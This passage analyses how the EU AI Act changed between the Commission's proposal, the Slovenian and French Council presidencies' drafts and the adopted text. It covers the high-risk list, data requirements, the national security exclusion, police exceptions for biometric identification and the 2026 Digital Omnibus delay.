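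### New entries on the high-risk list

A system can be high-risk because its use is on the Annex III list, or because it is part of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that needs an outside safety check under other EU laws. Slovenia redrafted the article on classification to make it clearer, but most of the substantive changes were in Annex III.

Slovenia added systems for setting insurance premiums, underwriting and assessing claims, because mistakes could shut people out of insurance or discriminate against them. The entry covered every kind of insurance, so software that priced travel insurance would have been treated like software that priced health insurance. Slovenia also added systems that control digital infrastructure or serve as its safety components, and systems that control emissions and pollution. It included the emissions and pollution systems because of the risk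 of irreversible damage to the environment and health.

Elsewhere Slovenia narrowed the list. The Commission had covered all software that allocates tasks to workers, but Slovenia covered it only where the allocation depends on a worker's behaviour or personal traits. A program that sends the nearest courier to each customer might no longer be covered, while one that gives the best shifts to the fastest couriers would be.

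The adopted Act lists AI in insurance as high-risk only for life and health cover, and AI in digital infrastructure only where the infrastructure is critical and the AI is a safety component. It does not list emissions control.

### Requirements a provider can meet

The Commission's proposal required the data for training and testing high-risk systems to be relevant, representative, free of errors and complete. Breaches of this requirement were among those subject to the highest fines. Several of the delegations that objected wanted to require only that the data come as close as possible to this standard.

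The bank's credit-scoring model is an example of the problem. Its 100,000 loan records will include customers who overstated their income, payments entered under the wrong account and forms with missing answers. The bank can correct some of these errors, but it cannot know whether the people it rejected would have repaid, because it never lent to them. The records will lack important information however much the bank spends, and the Commission's wording made no allowance for this.

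Under France's softer wording of Article 10, the bank could comply by checking its records, correcting what it can and dealing with the gaps it finds. The weakness is that "possible" may depend on how much a provider is willing to spend, so a small lender and a large one could reach very different conclusions. The adopted Act nonetheless keeps this qualifier, requiring data to be free of errors and complete "to the best extent possible".

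France also accepted that the requirements can conflict. Its report mentions tensions between accuracy and robustness, and between privacy and fairness. For example, a bank needs to know which applicants belong to ethnic minorities to check whether its model treats them worse, but data protection law requires it to collect as little personal data as possible. France wanted to give providers some flexibility in making such compromises when they manage risks. It also limited the risks they must address to those linked to a system's development, where they can take realistic measures, and reduced the technical paperwork for small firms.

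This was a sensible correction for data, which can never be perfect. The flexibility over conflicts between requirements is harder to judge, because a provider could use it to excuse not meeting the more expensive one.

### The adopted definition and the 2026 delay

In December 2022 the Council adopted the Czech approach. Pingen writes in *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act* that the Council's general approach limited AI to systems developed through machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches.

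The adopted Act has no list of techniques. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after release and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The Act keeps Slovenia's emphasis on inference and, in a recital, the Czech exclusion of systems based on rules defined only by people. Separately, it exempts a system on the high-risk list from the requirements if the system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task, but never if it profiles people.

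The Commission published guidelines on the definition in February 2025. They treat expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI but exclude basic data processing, simple prediction and some traditional optimisation methods. In discussing the optimisation methods, they mention logistic regression, a standard technique for calculating credit scores. A lender could therefore argue that its model is not AI, even though credit scoring is on the high-risk list. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice would make the final decision.

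Lenders will not need the argument for some time. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Council gave final approval on 29 June 2026, according to the law firm Garrigues. The law is dated 8 July and appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the rules would have begun to apply.

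Systems on the Annex III list now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and those in regulated products have until 2 August 2028. Sidley's *EU Lawmakers Reach Provisional Agreement to Delay Key EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) gave these dates before the final votes, and the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that the adopted law includes these delays of 16 and 12 months.

In the agreed text from the Council of the EU, a safety component must be meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. Software that only makes a lift ride more comfortable would probably not qualify. Where product laws already give equivalent protection, the Commission can limit overlapping AI requirements. Providers and users of systems that are not high-risk may also process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias where strictly necessary, which makes the conflict between privacy and fairness a little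 easier to manage.

The amending law also adds to the list of banned practices. From 2 December 2026, it will ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Providers of systems not intended for this can comply by taking adequate measures to prevent it.

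## The carve-outs for national security and law enforcement

The Council's drafts under both presidencies excluded national security from the Act, so none of its bans or requirements would apply to an intelligence service using facial recognition software for that purpose. The Act would still cover police use of the same software, with exceptions to particular rules. For example, an exception might let the police start using a high-risk system before anyone had assessed it, but the other rules for high-risk systems would still apply.

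### One word in Article 2(3)

The Commission had excluded only AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". In the Council of the EU's draft of 29 November 2021, Slovenia extended the exclusion to "military or national security purposes". It relied on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. Slovenia presented the change as a clarification, on the view that the EU already had no power over national security.

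France kept the extension but put square brackets around "exclusively" in the Council of the EU's consolidated text of 15 June 2022. Square brackets in Council drafts usually mark unsettled wording, and a lot depended on this word.

Suppose the authorities buy cameras with facial recognition for a railway station. The intelligence service uses them to look for suspected terrorists, and the police use them to look for people wanted for minor offences. If the exclusion contains the word "exclusively", the Act covers the system because ordinary policing is one of its purposes, and the police have to obey the limits on real-time identification, which rule out searches for minor offenders. Without the word, the whole system might fall outside the Act because it is used for national security purposes, even when the police are using it. A court could limit the exclusion to the intelligence service's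 own searches, but the sentence refers to systems, not uses. On the broader reading, a government could exempt almost any surveillance system from the Act by finding one national security use for it.

France applied the brackets inconsistently. In the accompanying recital, "exclusively" is bracketed in the text on military systems but not in the text on national security.

Even with "exclusively", the wording left a gap. The exclusion applied to systems developed *or* used exclusively for the excluded purposes, so cameras built only for the intelligence service might stay outside the Act after the service handed them to the police. Slovenia had closed this gap for military systems with a recital that brought them back under the Act if anyone used them for something else, but it did not do the same for national security systems.

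### The treaty and the courts

The wording of the treaty and the example of earlier laws supported the governments' position. Kazim, Güçlütürk and colleagues (2022), in *Proposed EU AI Act*, criticised the exclusion but conceded that it was in line with other EU legislation, such as the General Data Protection Regulation. However, they said exemptions in other laws are usually well defined and limited to specific situations, whereas "national security" in the AI Act was extremely vague. Each government would decide what it meant, so the same system could be exempt in one country and regulated in another. They also feared that states would use the exclusion to carry out mass surveillance. People would have to trust the state instead of being protected by the documentation and reporting in the Commission's text.

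The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil-society organisation based in The Hague, went further and proposed its own amendment. In *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, which Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and several other groups endorsed, ECNL argued that the Act sets basic standards for products, such as accuracy and security, and leaves national security policy to governments. ECNL also considered it impossible to say in advance that a technology is only for national security, since developers do not build separate programs for investigating drug gangs and bomb threats. Its example was Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group that was nominally for national security but that police forces allegedly also used and abused.

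ECNL also found the military exclusion unclear. It asked, for instance, whether soldiers using facial and emotion recognition on a peacekeeping mission would be acting for a "military purpose". Its amendment would rule out a blanket exclusion for national security. Governments would have to show that an exemption was necessary and proportionate, and EU law, including the Charter of Fundamental Rights, would still apply.

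ECNL's main legal argument came from *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice on the retention of telecommunications data. The Court held that a national security purpose alone "cannot render EU law inapplicable". It also described national security as preventing and punishing activities that could seriously destabilise a country's fundamental structures or directly threaten its population, such as terrorism. In the railway station, that description would cover the search for terrorists but not the search for minor offenders.

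The judgment weakens the claim that the treaty required such a broad exclusion. It does not show that the exclusion was unlawful, because the Parliament and the Council can choose not to regulate something that the EU has the power to regulate. ECNL's practical objection is harder to answer. An intelligence service needs accurate facial recognition as much as anyone, and the drafts gave no test for telling its work from that of the police. Some governments shared this concern. In France's progress report of May 2022, the Council of the EU recorded broad support for the exclusion but also requests to clarify what "national security" meant.

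### Slovenia's changes for the police

The Commission's proposed ban on police use of real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places had three exceptions. Police could use it to search for specific potential victims of crime, including missing children, or to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety. They could also use it to look for the perpetrators or suspects of any of the 32 types of offence in the EU's rules on the European arrest warrant, if the offence carried a maximum sentence of at least three years. A court or an independent authority would have to approve each use, normally in advance, and each country could allow all, some or none of these uses. Ireland and Denmark have special arrangements in justice matters, so the rules would not fully bind them.

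Slovenia held an online workshop on 30 September 2021 on what the proposal would mean for justice and home affairs, and it changed several of these limits two months later. The first change allowed anyone acting on behalf of the police, such as a private security company running the cameras, to carry out the identification. Statewatch drew attention to this as a new permission, but the change also extended the ban. The Commission had defined law enforcement as the work of law enforcement authorities, so a company scanning crowds for the police could have argued that the ban did not apply to it.

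Slovenia also expanded the list of aims to include threats to health and to critical infrastructure, such as the electricity network. It appears to have dropped the requirement that a threat be "imminent". Police with specific evidence that a group planned to sabotage a substation within the next year could then ask to scan faces nearby without showing that an attack was close. The authority would still have to find the scan necessary and proportionate. A smaller addition allowed searches for convicts, such as escaped prisoners.

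In urgent cases, the Commission's proposal would have let the police start using the system without authorisation and request it during or after use. The new draft was stricter on this point, although Slovenia's progress report, quoted by Statewatch, described the authorisation process as "extended". The police would have to request authorisation without undue delay during use, and stop immediately if the authority refused. The draft did not require them to delete matches already found.

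Slovenia also removed crime analytics from the high-risk list. The Commission's entry covered software that searches large data sets from different sources for unknown patterns or hidden relationships. For example, the police might combine phone records, bank transfers and number plates to find unsuspected members of a smuggling ring. Slovenia gave no reason for the change in its introduction to the draft. Software that profiles individuals remained on the list, so some of these tools would still be high-risk. But a program that only looks for links between records would no longer have to meet the requirements on data and human oversight, even though a false link can make an innocent person a suspect.

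### France's meeting with home affairs officials

France handled the police provisions separately from the rest of its redraft. It set out its changes in a Council of the EU note dated 4 April 2022, and WP TELECOM discussed them three days later at a joint meeting with justice and home affairs officials. France wanted to take account of the "particular constraints" of law enforcement, and most of its changes gave the police more freedom.

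Some of this freedom came from the definitions. France's June text excluded systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as an automatic passport gate, because they are likely to have little effect on people's rights. This is reasonable, since the gate compares a traveller with one photograph and does not search a database. France's change to the definition of "real-time" is more doubtful. The Commission's definition included short delays, so that the police could not avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes before comparing faces. France's definition appears to cover only identification that is instantaneous or nearly so, and it put the warning about short delays only in a recital.

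The ban also depended on what counted as a publicly accessible place. France defined this as a place open to an undetermined number of people, even if they need a ticket. A recital gave examples ranging from cafés to stadiums, and excluded prisons and border control areas. In an airport, the ban would therefore apply in the check-in hall but not at passport control, where the authorities could scan the face of everyone arriving, including asylum seekers. The system would still be high-risk, because that classification did not depend on where it was used.

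France kept Slovenia's list of aims and added more offences. Each country could include specific offences outside the European list if they carried a maximum sentence of at least five years. Ordinary burglary is not on the European list, but many countries punish it severely enough to add it. The new wording also referred to finding "a natural person" for a criminal investigation, which could include a witness as well as a suspect. The EU's data protection authorities had thought even the Commission's exceptions were too wide. In their joint opinion, which ECNL quotes, they warned that the number of suspects would "almost always" be high enough to justify continuous use.

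Another exception allowed officers to use biometric identification without prior authorisation on someone who refused or was unable to identify themselves. France gave the example of a person who cannot say who they are because of an accident or a medical condition. France may have needed this exception because its draft ban could have covered an officer holding a scanner in front of one person's face. Its May report referred to "biometric identification" without the word "remote", which the Czech presidency put back in October, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Czech Presidency of EU Council clarifies certain concepts, competences*.

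France also changed the rules for high-risk systems in emergencies. The Commission had already proposed that a national market surveillance authority, which checks that products comply with the law, could allow the use of a system before its conformity assessment was complete. France let the police start without this permission if there was an urgent threat to public security or to someone's life. They could ask for it afterwards, and would have to stop if the authority refused. This may save lives, but the police would be relying on a system that had not been fully assessed when a mistake could do the most damage.

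The last of the main exceptions was to the Commission's proposed rule that anyone using an emotion recognition system must tell the people exposed to it. France exempted systems that the law permits in criminal investigations, so detectives could analyse a suspect's face or voice for signs of stress without telling the suspect. The system would remain high-risk under the entry on polygraphs and similar tools. France attached no safeguards for the people affected to this exception, although it required them in the similar exception for systems that sort people into categories by their biometric data.

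Some delegations wanted a separate law, or at least a separate chapter, for the authorities responsible for policing, migration, asylum and financial investigations. According to France's progress report, the vast majority supported a single law for all sectors. But they remained split over how strict it should be, and those who wanted looser rules asked for fewer bans and fewer policing uses on the high-risk list. Under a single law, the police had to meet the same basic requirements as other users unless an exception applied. Their exceptions therefore appeared throughout the text, including in the provisions on confidentiality and on the EU database of high-risk systems.

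### National security in the adopted Act

In its general approach of December 2022, the Council dropped the word "exclusively" and excluded activities concerning military, defence or national security matters, whoever carried them out. The Parliament and the Council restored the word in the final negotiations. The adopted Article 2(3) excludes systems to the extent that they are sold or used exclusively for these purposes, "regardless of the type of entity". According to a recital, a system intended for both an excluded purpose and ordinary policing falls under the Act. If the police and an intelligence service use the same cameras in a railway station, the police therefore have to follow the Act, but the intelligence service does not when it is searching for terrorists.

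*France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) covers the later negotiations. It was written for Investigate Europe, a group of investigative journalists who obtained more than 100 internal documents. On 18 November 2022, France told the other ambassadors in Coreper that the exclusion of security and defence must be kept "at all costs". Eight other governments, including those of Italy, Sweden and the Czech Republic, supported France's position at a later meeting. All the meetings the journalists quote took place in November 2022 or later, so they do not show what France sought while it held the presidency. The brackets around "exclusively" would fit France's later position, but a presidency may also add brackets because other delegations cannot agree.

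A climate protest would rarely meet the Court's description of a threat to national security, so Maggiore and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the police could now freely use AI to watch climate protests if they had national security concerns. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, told the journalists that the Court interprets the national security exception very restrictively and that private companies doing such work are still subject to EU law. Anton Ekker, a Dutch lawyer, pointed out that national constitutions also protect people's rights. But the police may themselves decide that a protest threatens national security, and the Act does not require them to ask anyone first. As Rosamunde van Brakel of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel told the journalists, oversight in most cases begins only after the violation.

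### Policing in the adopted Act

The Council's general approach still allowed the police to use real-time biometric identification in public places when strictly necessary, according to Biometric Update's *EU countries agree to common position on biometrics in AI Act*. The Parliament voted in June 2023 for a complete ban on it. The compromise in Article 5 is in most respects stricter than France's draft.

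| | France's text, June 2022 | Adopted Act |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | Potential victims of crime, including missing children | Victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and missing people |
| Threats | Specific and substantial threats to critical infrastructure, life, health or physical safety; terrorist attacks | Specific, substantial and imminent threats to life or physical safety; genuine threats of a terrorist attack |
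| Offences | 32 types with a maximum sentence of at least three years, or other specific offences with at least five | 16 types with a maximum sentence of at least four years |
| Urgent use | Request authorisation without undue delay during the use | Request authorisation within 24 hours |
| If the authority refuses | Stop immediately | Stop immediately and delete the data and results |

In November 2023, France, Italy, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Bulgaria and Hungary pressed for a longer list of offences, according to Maggiore and colleagues. At the same meeting, Greece demanded an explicit exclusion for prisons and border zones. France had put such an exclusion in a recital more than a year earlier, and it remains in a recital to the adopted Act.

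Much else in the two presidencies' drafts survived. Crime analytics is not on the adopted high-risk list. The police do not need prior authorisation under the Act for identity checks, and in an emergency they can start using a high-risk system and ask for permission afterwards. If the authority refuses, they must stop using the system and must now also discard the results. They can also use emotion recognition in investigations without telling people, though the Act requires safeguards that France's draft did not mention.

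Both presidencies continued to classify software that predicts offences from people's profiles as high-risk. In late 2023, Spain, Ireland, the Czech Republic and Finland argued against a complete ban. The adopted Act bans systems that assess someone's risk of offending solely from profiling or personality traits. A system that also uses objective facts about a crime can be lawful, but it is high-risk.

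The bans and the limits on real-time identification have applied since 2 February 2025. The Digital Omnibus postponed the requirements for high-risk systems used by the police to December 2027. A police force that wants to scan faces in a station already needs a legal basis in national law and an authorisation, but the software does not have to meet the Act's accuracy requirements until then.
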